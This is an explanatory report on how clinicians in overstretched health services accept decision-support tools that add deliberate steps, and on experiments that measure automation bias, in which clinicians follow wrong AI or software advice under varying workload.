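# Clinician Acceptance of AI Tools That Slow Decisions: Added Steps, Workload and Automation Bias in Overstretched Public Health Services

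## Decision support, added steps and short consultations

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient. Examples include a reminder that a child is due a vaccine, a warning that two drugs interact, and a written comment from an AI system on a proposed diagnosis. Most of these tools are meant to help clinicians make good decisions faster, but some slow them down on purpose. They hold back a prescription until the clinician has dealt with a warning, or withhold advice until the clinician has formed a view without it. Designers add these delays because people who receive automated advice tend to check less for themselves, which researchers call automation bias.

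In a crowded public clinic, an added step takes time from the next patient, and clinicians may skip it, click through it or stop using the tool. Much of the direct evidence on their behaviour comes from simulations or from one private clinic network in Kenya, so it applies only partly to public services.

### From fixed rules to language models

Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, define decision support by its use of patient-specific data, which separates it from an online textbook or a printed guideline. In older systems, people write fixed rules that pair a condition with a response. For example, if the record lists warfarin and the doctor orders ibuprofen, the system shows a warning. The rule gives the same answer every time, and anyone with access to it can look up why the warning appeared. But it can use only the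 information that staff have entered in the correct fields.

Research on clinical decision support still deals mostly with rule-based tools. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) covers 67 papers on hospital tools. Of these, 45 dealt with tools that follow rules, guidelines or set algorithms, 13 with AI or machine learning, and two with a mixture, while seven did not make the type clear.

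A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can read clinical notes and write advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested an LLM tool named AI Consult in Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), they write that rule-based tools can help clinicians in low- and middle-income countries follow protocols, but that rigid logic, heavy data entry and a poor fit with daily work have limited the benefit. An LLM is attractive because it can take in ordinary notes. However, it can also invent content, and its training text comes largely from high-income health systems, where diseases, styles of note-taking and resources differ from those of a Nairobi clinic.

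### One prescription and the places for a step

In an invented case, a doctor sees a 70-year-old patient with a painful knee and plans to prescribe ibuprofen. The patient takes warfarin, which slows clotting, and adding ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding.

Advice can arrive at several moments. When the doctor opens the record, a side panel may list the warfarin and the latest kidney test, and the doctor is free to ignore it. When the doctor looks for a treatment, an order set (a ready-made list of usual treatments for a complaint) may put paracetamol at the top. A calculator may check the dose. Once the doctor has entered the ibuprofen, a warning may suggest cancelling or changing it. Kouri and colleagues classify this as a critiquing function. A message may also reach a pharmacist an hour later, after the patient has gone home.

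An LLM can detect dangers that are recorded only in free text. Suppose a hospital started a patient on warfarin last week and mentioned it only in a letter, so the drug is missing from the clinic's own list. A rule that checks the list will produce no warning, but an LLM that reads the letter may produce one. The LLM may also misread a letter about stopping warfarin and warn of a danger that no longer exists, and the doctor then has to find the letter to check.

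An added step, or friction, is anything a tool deliberately makes the clinician do or wait for before a decision goes through. A slow computer also costs time, but nobody intended that delay as a safeguard. In the case of the painful knee, the main kinds look like this:

- Waiting: the button that signs the prescription stays grey for ten seconds while the warning is on the screen.
- Deciding first: the doctor enters a choice of painkiller, and only then does the software display its own suggestion.
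- Giving a reason: to go ahead with the ibuprofen, the doctor has to pick or type a justification.
- Acknowledging an alert: a box covers the prescription until the doctor clicks to close it. This is an interruptive alert.
- Being blocked: the order cannot go through unless the doctor changes it or obtains an exception, for instance from a senior pharmacist. This is a hard stop.

Having clinicians decide before they see the advice is the clearest example of a cognitive forcing function, an added step meant to make the user reason about the case before accepting advice. Clicking a box need not involve any reasoning, yet hospitals have mostly installed steps of this kind. In the papers that Newton and colleagues reviewed, interruptive medication alerts were the most common type of tool, and a few hospitals used hard stops, one of them to reduce laboratory tests. The review's table of tools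 doesn't include a waiting period or a requirement to decide first.

The kinds of added step also differ in which patients' visits they lengthen. If doctors must enter their own choice before every prescription, every patient's visit gets longer. An alert lengthens only the visits in which it appears, but a badly tuned one may appear in most visits, and clinicians then give each alert less attention (alert fatigue).

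When a tool requires a reason, it usually requires one only from clinicians who override its advice by keeping their original decision, so agreeing is quicker. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, an opinion essay on hospital AI, argues that when departing from the software's recommendation means more documentation or a review, following it can seem safer than using one's own judgment. If that is right, a step that designers meant as a prompt to think could push a hurried doctor towards accepting wrong advice.

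### Acceptance, uptake and adherence

Clinicians' "use" of a tool can mean several things, and a tool may rate high on one measure and low on another. Acceptance is what clinicians say about the tool, uptake is the share of eligible cases in which they use it, and adherence is the share of its advice that they follow.

In a hypothetical clinic, 20 clinicians have a tool that gives advice on antibiotics whenever they open it. In a survey, 16 of them call it useful, an acceptance rate of 80%. Over a month, the clinic sees 1,000 patients for whom the tool could give advice. Clinicians open it for 150 of these patients, an uptake of 15%, and follow its advice for 120 of the 150, an adherence rate of 80%. They therefore follow the advice for only 12% of eligible patients, although the acceptance and adherence figures alone would make the tool look successful.

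If the same advice instead opens automatically for all 1,000 patients and stays on the screen until someone responds, uptake is 100% by design. If clinicians follow the advice 50 times, adherence drops to 5%, and responses to the next survey may be much less favourable.

Measured uptake also depends on the denominator. Kouri and colleagues found studies that counted uptake by event (alerts answered), by patient, or by clinician, where a single use can count as uptake. If 18 of the 20 clinicians in the example opened the antibiotic tool at least once, its uptake is 90% by clinician and 15% by patient. High adherence also doesn't prove that care is good. If 30 of the 120 recommendations that clinicians followed were wrong, patients would have done better if the clinicians had been more sceptical.

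Published trials seldom report uptake. Of the 443 trials that otherwise qualified for the review by Kouri and colleagues, only 55 (12.4%) did. When a trial omits uptake, a disappointing result could mean that the advice was poor or that hardly anyone looked at it. Across the 55 trials, average pooled uptake was 34.2% (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%), but results varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any single tool. Research on hospital tools tends to focus on acceptance. In the review by Newton and colleagues, 52% of papers used surveys or questionnaires, and 19% analysed data from the system itself.

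### How little time there is

There is no agreed cut-off for when a busy health service becomes overstretched. The closest measures are the time clinicians have for each patient and the number of people per doctor.

In the widest comparison of primary care consultation lengths, *International variations in primary care physician consultation time*, Irving and colleagues (2017) collected studies from 67 countries. Average consultations ran from 48 seconds in Bangladesh to 22.5 minutes in Sweden. In 18 countries, home to about half the world's population, the latest average was five minutes or less. Irving and colleagues suggest that a consultation shorter than about five minutes may amount to little more than triage and issuing prescriptions. In Pakistan, Bangladesh and China, where primary care had no appointment system, one doctor might see more than 90 patients a day.

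Some of these figures are old. The search covered 1946 to 2016, and some of the Bangladeshi measurements date from 1994. The analysis also did not account for differences between public and private practices.

*Global health worker visit time variation* (Murphy, Raza and colleagues, 2026) covers only studies published from 2017 onwards and includes nurses, specialists and other health workers as well as family doctors. Its average visit times, which exclude procedures, are longer.

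| Group | Studies | Average visit in minutes (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 124 | 21.5 (18.7–24.2) |
| Upper-middle-income countries | 20 | 10.0 (8.0–12.0) |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 18 | 9.8 (6.6–13.0) |
| Low-income countries | 4 | 8.6 (5.5–11.7) |
| Africa (World Health Organization region) | 12 | 11.7 (7.8–15.5) |
| General practitioners, all countries | 55 | 13.4 (11.6–15.2) |

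Visit length differs greatly between high-income countries and the rest, but little among the poorer groups. The low-income figure rests on only four studies. The findings of the two reviews can both be correct because Murphy and colleagues averaged over studies, whereas the finding about half the world's population counts people, so a populous country with very short visits affects it far more.

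Consultations can be short even in rich countries. In 2023 the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) relayed a finding from the Health Foundation, a British charity, that the median consultation with a general practitioner (GP, or family doctor) lasted 10 minutes in the UK and Germany, against 15 to 25 minutes in the other countries surveyed. The Commonwealth Fund's *The Causes and Impacts of Burnout Among Primary Care Physicians*, which draws on a 2025 survey of 10,895 primary care doctors in ten rich countries, shows a similar divide. Three in four physicians in Germany see more than 150 patients in a typical week, while Swedish physicians spend the longest with each patient on routine visits. Doctors with long appointments can still have heavy workloads, however, and nearly half of the Swedish physicians with burnout blamed mainly the size and complexity of their patient list.

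England has barely more GPs than it had in 2015, but many more patients. The BMA's *Pressures in general practice*, which the British doctors' union updates monthly from official data, puts the number of fully qualified GPs in October 2026 at 29,417 full-time equivalents, just 53 more than in September 2015. Over the same period, registered patients rose by about 6 million to 63 million, and the average number of patients per full-time-equivalent GP rose by 10.3% to 2,137. *Counting GPs* (Pettigrew, 2025), using data up to September 2024, found that practices ranged from 1,204 patients per GP at the 5th percentile to 4,139 at the 95th. An added step that is tolerable in one practice may therefore be unworkable in another a few miles away.

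NHS England's *Appointments in General Practice, July 2026* (2026) records 34.9 million appointments for that month, 43.8% of them with a GP. NHS England warns that appointment records do not cover all of a practice's work, some of which is paperwork. In RCGP's *Tackling the GP workload crisis* (2026), GPs estimate that administration and bureaucracy take up 25.3% of their time, and any new demand from software adds to that work.

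The shortage is far worse in sub-Saharan Africa. Agweyu and colleagues cite about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people there, against an average of 3.9 in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. The African figure is equivalent to about one doctor for every 3,300 people and includes all doctors, whereas the English figure includes only GPs. In Kenya and many other countries, clinical officers with a three-year diploma therefore provide much of primary care, often with no senior colleague to ask. Good advice from software could help them more than it would help a specialist in a teaching hospital, but they may also find it harder to tell when the advice is wrong.

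Training more people would not by itself fill the staffing gap. The World Health Organization estimates in *Africa's health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026) that its African Region has 46% of the health workers it needs, yet about 943,000 trained health workers there had no job in 2024. England has a milder version of this problem. In a 2025 BMA survey, 56% of GPs across the UK wanted more NHS hours. Services in both places lack funded posts as well as people, so a manager who introduces a slower way of working cannot assume that anyone will pay for the extra time.

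### The conflict

A step that takes 30 seconds uses 5% of a ten-minute consultation and 10% of a five-minute one. A doctor who sees 30 patients a day and completes the step once for each spends 15 minutes on it, the length of one and a half ten-minute appointments.

The clinics least able to spare those minutes may be the ones where a check would catch the most. A clinician with five minutes has less time to take a history or read the record, and may miss more. Many of the studies that Irving and colleagues reviewed linked short consultations with overuse of antibiotics and with patients taking many medicines at once. The RCGP, a professional body for GPs, reports that 73% of GPs said excessive workload compromises patient safety, but this is the field's own opinion and does not measure harm. A hurried clinician may also rely more on the advice on the screen.

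But the same hurry that makes checking most valuable may also leave clinicians the least time for it. Modi describes clinicians who must look up the data behind a risk score, acknowledge the alert and record whether they agree, even when the patient's condition is already plain to them. Clinicians in that position can easily save time by clicking through the alert and moving on.

This hypothesis could be wrong for several reasons. Workload may affect checking less than the hypothesis assumes. A well-placed step may take only a few seconds, or prevent a second visit that would have taken ten minutes. Experienced clinicians may learn to slow down only for the cases that need it, in which case low uptake would reflect good judgment. A fair test would give clinicians the same step under light and heavy workloads, with some of the advice deliberately wrong. It would record their errors, the time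 they spent, and how often they did the checking the step was meant to prompt.

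## How often clinicians follow wrong automated advice

Clinicians gave up a correct answer for wrong automated advice in 0.2% of decisions in one recent experiment and 35% in another. Much of that gap arises because the researchers divided by different totals and tested tools that were wrong at very different rates.

### Commission and omission errors

Mosier and colleagues provide a widely used definition of automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on software that advises recruiters, quotes their description of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This means that people use the advice in place of seeking and weighing information themselves. Mosier and colleagues link the bias to commission errors, in which people act on wrong automated advice, and omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did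 not flag it.

Both errors could affect the patient with the painful knee who takes warfarin. In a commission error, the software recommends ibuprofen, and a doctor who would otherwise have remembered the warfarin prescribes it. In an omission error, the doctor chooses ibuprofen unprompted, and no warning appears because the warfarin is missing from the clinic's drug list. The doctor takes the lack of a warning as clearance and doesn't read the hospital's letter.

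A doctor who would have prescribed ibuprofen anyway, and never read such letters, has made an ordinary mistake, not one caused by automation bias. To measure automation bias, researchers need to know what the clinician would have done without the tool. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found both omission and commission errors when decision support was wrong, but most of the experiments below dealt with commission errors.

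### Measuring the bias

One measure is excess errors, which is the error rate with wrong advice minus the error rate with no advice. It requires unaided work for comparison, either by a separate group or by the same clinicians on similar cases. Researchers can also use it to measure omission errors, by comparing how many problems clinicians miss when a tool fails to flag them with how many they miss without a tool.

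The other common measure is harmful switching. Clinicians give an answer, see the advice and can then change their answer. Researchers take the correct first answers that were followed by wrong advice and count how many clinicians changed to wrong ones. This measures changes of mind directly, but it doesn't suit omission errors, because there is no advice to switch to.

In an invented example, doctors make 200 prescribing decisions. For each, they write down a first choice and then see advice, which is right in 160 cases and wrong in 40. Their first choices are right in 70% of each set.

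| | Right advice (160 cases) | Wrong advice (40 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First choice right | 112 | 28 |
| First choice wrong | 48 | 12 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 30 | 0 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 0 | 7 |
| Final choice right | 142 | 21 |

When the advice is wrong, the doctors end up wrong in 19 of 40 cases (47.5%), compared with 30% without advice, an excess of 17.5 percentage points. Of the 28 cases they would have got right without advice, they switch to the wrong answer in seven, a harmful switching rate of 25%. Those seven switches are also 17.5% of the cases with wrong advice and 3.5% of all 200 decisions, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a rate of 3.5% while a critic quotes 25%.

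Harmful switches also make up a smaller share of all decisions as the tool gets more accurate, even if the doctors check its advice no better. If the advice were wrong in only four of the 200 cases, equally trusting doctors would make about 0.7 harmful switches, or 0.35% of decisions. This helps explain the very low rate in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial in which pathologists read lung samples with and without AI. Of 5,264 readings with AI, 477 (9.1%) went from wrong to right, 32 (0.6%) lost accuracy, and only 12 (0.2%) met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. These are good results for the tool as a whole, but they do not show how a hospital's pathologists would respond when the tool is wrong.

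Overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice, also means little without a measure of underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice. In the example, the doctors kept a wrong first choice in 18 of the 48 cases where the advice would have corrected it, an underreliance rate of 37.5%. The tool still raised the number of correct decisions from 140 to 163.

Suppose the clinic now adds a step that makes the doctors more suspicious of all advice. Harmful switches drop from seven to three, and helpful ones drop from 30 to 20. The rate of harmful switching falls from 25% to 11%, but the doctors now make 157 right decisions instead of 163. A doctor who never read the advice would score 0% for overreliance. The extra step might still be worthwhile if harmful switches were more dangerous than missed helpful ones, but a clinic can judge that only if it has figures for both harmful and helpful switches.

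### Early experiments in prescribing and mammography

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research on the subject, focusing on healthcare. They pooled four studies and found that wrong decision support raised the risk of a commission error by 26% compared with no decision support. This is a relative increase, so doctors who made 30 errors per 100 cases unaided would make about 38 with wrong advice.

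Kate Goddard then ran an experiment with 26 general practitioners (family doctors) from the UK's public health system, the National Health Service (NHS), which she reported in her doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012). For each of 20 written cases online, the doctors chose a prescription, saw advice from a simulated support system, and could then change their choice. The advice was right in 70% of cases and wrong in the rest, with the two mixed in random order.

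Overall, the advice raised correct prescriptions from 50.4% to 58.3% of the 520 cases, with doctors making 68 helpful switches and 27 harmful ones. The harmful switches were 5.2% of all cases, the figure other researchers usually compare, but 17.3% of the 156 cases with wrong advice. Goddard notes that earlier studies found rates of 6% to 11% of all cases but did not report how often their tools were wrong, so it is hard to say whether her doctors were more careful than those in the earlier studies.

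Her figures also allow a rough estimate of how often wrong advice led doctors to abandon a correct prescription. Because she assigned the wrong advice at random, about half of the 156 prescriptions that received it, or roughly 79, should have been correct at first. If so, the doctors abandoned about 34% of them. By the same reasoning, about 180 prescriptions started out wrong and received right advice, and the doctors corrected about 38% of those. On these estimates, they followed good advice only slightly more readily than bad. This is consistent with Goddard's own test, in which harmful switches made up 28.4% of all switches that changed whether the answer was right, close to the 30% of advice that was wrong. Her doctors saw only the recommendation, with no reasons or sources to help them judge it.

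The doctors' opinions of the tool did not reliably predict whether they followed its advice. Four of the 26 called the simulator unreliable at the end, yet all four had changed prescriptions on its advice, and two of them had made harmful switches. Doctors who trusted the simulator changed prescriptions more often, but trust in decision support generally made no significant difference. Doctors with more clinical experience made fewer switches overall. They also made fewer harmful switches, but with only 27 of these in the study, the difference was not statistically significant.

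A mailing company sent Goddard's invitation to 3,005 family doctors, of whom 119 opened the message and 23 clicked through to the study. Those who took part may have been unusually interested in software. They also worked through the cases when they chose, with no patients waiting. Goddard had planned to put some of them under time pressure but dropped this because so few had signed up.

Dratsch and colleagues later found a far stronger effect among radiologists reading mammograms. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish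 trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the automated suggestion was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment with trained pathologists, likewise found that experience seemed to reduce but not eliminate dependence on AI.

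The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestion, so the differences are not excess errors. Part of each gap may be the help that radiologists got from right suggestions. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made them trust the tool more than they would one that had made visible mistakes from the first day. But a real tool that works well for months gives its users a much longer run of correct suggestions.

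### The trial in Pakistan

The participants in these experiments had no special training in the weaknesses of AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors with such training would still follow wrong advice from an LLM. The trial, published in 2026, ran between June and August 2025 and involved 44 registered physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output.

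Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For every case, they could use conventional resources and choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. A randomly chosen half of the physicians had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters little to the result because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

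Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from, assessing the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Participating physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with some flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. According to the trial's registration, as reproduced by MedPath, the best diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative earned nine, so an answer could lose marks without being completely wrong.

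These averages may understate the effect of a flawed recommendation on a physician who read it. Half of the cases in the flawed group had sound advice. If the harm was limited to the other half, the loss there was about twice the average, or some 28 points. Also, only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

The course evidently did not fully protect these physicians from following wrong advice. But every participant had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The physicians were also not especially rushed. They had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, which is longer than the average visit in low- and middle-income countries, and they had no patient to examine.

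Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a more basic objection in a reply to the trial. They argue that any inaccurate information harms reasoning, so the result does not isolate an effect of automation. A physician may also do worse after receiving a misleading referral letter or wrong advice from a consultant. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, counts a larger gap between the groups' scores as stronger automation bias. They object that the same gap could appear if physicians treated ChatGPT like any other source that is usually right.

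The objection has merit, because both groups received advice from the same software and only its accuracy differed. Testing it would require a control group that received the same flawed recommendations, word for word, under the name of a human colleague. If physicians in that group also lost 14 points, there would be no reason to speak of a bias towards automation. If they lost only five, the remaining nine would be due to the belief that the advice came from a machine.

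A few experiments have varied whether clinicians were told that advice came from AI or from a person. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites two in which clinicians with a negative view of AI accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a person. Such clinicians could therefore be more likely to follow wrong advice from a colleague than from AI.

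A group with no advice would show whether physicians with partly flawed advice do worse than physicians working alone. In an earlier trial by the same team, 58 physicians with the same amount of training scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional online resources, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works. If the physicians in the later trial would also have scored about 43% without ChatGPT, even those who received errors in half of their cases were better off with it. This is only a possibility, because the cases in the two trials may have differed in difficulty.

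Other studies that did measure unaided performance show that wrong advice can push clinicians below it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations cut diagnostic accuracy significantly below baseline. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* covers a study in which clinicians shown systematically biased AI predictions also fell below their baseline accuracy.

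The patient is harmed equally whether the doctor deferred to a machine or simply believed something false, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. If doctors believe wrong advice from a colleague as readily as from AI, warning them about AI will achieve little. Checking the advice against the patient's record is then the better safeguard, because it works for advice from any source.

### Accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice

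Few experiments report both overreliance and underreliance. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer to each from CORA, an LLM-based system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physician judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer before giving a final answer.

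Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones, 17 of them after wrong advice from CORA. Those 17 cases of harmful switching were 2.3% of all decisions, but 35% of the 48 in which the physician started out right and CORA was wrong. The physicians rejected CORA's correct answer in 36% of the cases where they had started out wrong, a similar rate of underreliance.

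The dermatologists' 35% is close to the rough estimate of 34% for Goddard's family doctors, who used a much simpler system 14 years earlier. The dermatologists accepted good advice in 64% of the cases where they needed it, compared with about 38% for the family doctors. The experiments differ in specialty and in many other ways, but they provide no evidence that clinicians have become better at rejecting bad advice.

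Citations seem to have made physicians more likely to follow CORA's advice, whether it was right or wrong. When CORA was right and physicians had first been wrong, they adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases if they judged that at least one citation supported it, compared with 34.0% if they saw no support. When CORA was wrong and physicians had first been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA's, but in only eight of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the support at random, so physicians who already leaned towards CORA's answer may have judged its sources more kindly. The experiment did include a checking step, since physicians had to assess every source before they could finish, but most of those who thought a source supported the wrong answer still followed it.

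Both this experiment and Goddard's also made clinicians commit to an answer before seeing any advice, because harmful switching cannot be counted otherwise. In an ordinary clinic, the advice may well appear first. If deciding first protects clinicians from bad advice, they would follow bad advice more often there than in these experiments.

Underreliance gets less attention in safety debates, but it can cancel out much of a good tool's value. Jackson and colleagues cite a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to an LLM did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the LLM alone did better than the physicians. In the earlier Pakistani trial, GPT-4o alone also outscored the physicians who used it, though the physicians did better in 31% of cases, often because of warning signs or context. According to a 2026 Medical Economics report on an essay about humans checking AI, people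 distrust and override algorithmic advice in roughly three-quarters of relevant studies, even after hearing that it is more accurate than their own judgment. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

### When AI advice helps

Jackson and colleagues screened 5,850 articles to explain why AI advice only sometimes improves clinicians' decisions. They kept 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. The most consistent finding was that wrong advice lowered performance, as it did in nine of the ten studies they counted on this question. Clinicians still agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice, and rated it as less useful. Experts and more self-confident clinicians were less likely to follow it.

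Expertise had a mixed effect on how much clinicians gained from AI. In nine studies, AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, in six it helped non-experts more, and in two it helped experts more. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to how accurate the clinician is compared with the tool. A junior doctor who is right 60% of the time has much to gain from a tool that is right 85% of the time, while a specialist who is right 95% of the time would mostly lose accuracy by deferring to it. Experts tend to trust AI less, which makes sense because they have less to gain from it, but clinicians at every level often could not tell which recommendations were wrong.

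The review supports few firm rules for designing such tools. Explanations of the AI's reasoning improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, they made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Clinicians agreed more with instructions about what to do than with neutral information. In the one study that compared when advice was shown, clinicians did better overall if they saw it before making their own assessment, which counts against the idea that they should decide first. Jackson and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop trying to raise trust in AI and aim for "appropriate trust", in which clinicians accept advice only when it deserves acceptance.

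This evidence comes from settings very unlike a crowded public clinic. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical environments. Senior doctors took part in 42 of the studies and nurses in only three, although nurses and clinical officers provide much of the care in the most understaffed systems. Twenty-nine studies used images or video, 12 used simulated AI, and three used LLMs. Only one followed clinicians over time, so there is little evidence on whether they learn to spot a tool's typical mistakes after a few months of use.

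### Beyond agreement with the tool

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that studies in the field focus too narrowly on measuring trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the task the AI was built for. Such studies assume that a clinician either accepts or rejects an output, and that the output answers the same question the clinician faces.

Real decisions often don't fit that pattern, because a clinician may take only part of a recommendation or use it as a prompt to think of something else. Suppose an AI tool wrongly suggests malaria in a child with fever. An experiment that scores only the diagnosis would count a clinician's agreement as a commission error, but in a clinic the same clinician might order a malaria test, see a negative result and look for another cause. Sivaraman and colleagues make this point about earlier studies of misleading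 AI, saying that bad advice can still lead to a test or an early follow-up that improves the outcome.

The mismatch can also make a tool look better in an experiment than it does in practice. Clinicians may take advice seriously when an experiment presents it at the right moment, but ignore it in practice because it arrives after they have entered the order. Reliance scores also don't measure some benefits, such as when an explanation helps a doctor justify a decision to colleagues or discuss it with a patient. Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of reliance where they fit, but want experiments to reproduce more of the clinician's actual work.

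Their criticism applies most strongly to the mammography experiment and to Chanda and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, where the clinician could only pick the right answer or a wrong one. It applies less to the Pakistani trial, which marked evidence and next steps as well as the diagnosis and still found a large loss. It also applies less to prescribing, because when a doctor signs for a drug that a tool recommends, the tool's task and the doctor's decision are nearly the same, and the patient may take the first dose before anyone reviews the prescription.

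A later test can protect the child with fever only if the clinic has malaria tests in stock and someone has time to read the result. Where neither is certain, a wrong suggestion that a clinician accepts is more likely to go uncorrected, so the rate at which clinicians follow wrong advice becomes a better guide to harm.

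## What workload and time pressure do to checking and reliance

No experiment has firmly shown that busy clinicians accept more wrong advice, though many writers assume they do. Most of the clinicians who received wrong advice in these experiments had plenty of time. People with less time do tend to give advice more weight, which partly supports the assumption.

### The usual explanation

A brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, links cognitive overload to errors and to "default thinking" in place of conscious analysis. Checking AI advice against the patient's data or a reference, which researchers call verification, adds to this load. To verify a suggested dose, a doctor may have to find the latest kidney test, open a drug reference and keep both in mind while the patient is talking. When doctors have too much to do, they can easily skip this check because the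 advice is usually right and nothing visibly goes wrong. They then accept the advice unread or half-read, and any error in it reaches the patient.

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* states that a heavier cognitive load makes decisions more uncertain and so increases automation bias. The review *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports only "considerable concern" that clinicians will rely too heavily on software when they are short of time or overworked.

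If the explanation is right, clinicians will check less when they have decision support, and less still when they are busy. Wrong advice will also add more errors under a heavy workload than under a light one. Testing this last prediction means comparing the increases in errors, not the totals, because busy people make more mistakes anyway. Suppose doctors without support make errors in 20% of cases on a quiet day and 30% on a busy one. If wrong advice raises these rates to 40% and 50%, it adds 20 percentage points on both days, and the busy doctors are no more prone to automation bias. If the explanation is right, the increase should be larger on the busy day, say from 30% to 65%.

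Heavier reliance on an AI tool is not always a mistake, because a rushed doctor can be less accurate than the tool. A study that finds more reliance under pressure must also report what happened when the advice was wrong before anyone can call the change harmful.

"Workload" also covers several conditions, such as a difficult case, an interruption from a colleague, a deadline, a tired clinician or a long queue. Researchers usually vary only one of these at a time, and the results differ.

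### Difficulty and interruptions in electronic prescribing

Lyell and colleagues tested the effects of task difficulty and interruptions on 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student worked through nine written cases in a simulated prescribing system. Each case included a short history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. Students had to prescribe everything except medicines they believed to be mistakes, and they could open a standard Australian drug reference at any time.

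Three of the nine cases had no decision support. In another three, the support was correct, alerting only to the dangerous medicine. In the last three, it missed the dangerous medicine and gave a false alert for a safe one, so a student could make an omission error by prescribing the dangerous medicine and a commission error by leaving out the safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally incorrect, and that they should always double-check them in the drug reference. The support was actually wrong in half of the cases that had it.

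Without support, students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of cases. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%, while incorrect support raised it to 77.8%. The report describes this increase as 28.7% more errors, but the figure is in percentage points, and the relative increase is about 58%. Students left out a safe medicine in 64.3% of cases with false alerts, compared with 7.4% without support.

The researchers made some cases harder by listing eight medicines instead of three and giving more facts about the patient. In some of the three-medicine cases, they interrupted students who were reading the drug reference. These students had to find and remember three pieces of information and calculate a dose before returning to the prescription.

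| Type of case | Missed the dangerous medicine, no support | Missed it, wrong support | Left out the safe medicine, no support | Left it out, wrong support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three medicines | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Three medicines, with interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Eight medicines | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Neither difficulty nor interruption made automation bias worse. If anything, wrong support did the most harm in the simple cases, where it added 33.3 percentage points to omission errors, compared with 24.5 in the interrupted cases and 26.7 in the long ones. It added 65.8, 53.5 and 51.7 points to commission errors, respectively.

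This result counts against the usual explanation, but not decisively. Unaided students did not miss dangerous medicines more often when the lists were longer, so the two levels of difficulty may have been too close together. Students given incorrect decision support already missed the danger in almost 80% of the simple cases, which left little room for the figure to rise. The experiment was also sized to detect differences of 25 points or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. However, Lyell and colleagues point out that Goddard's harder cases lowered her doctors' unaided accuracy and still had no effect on commission errors.

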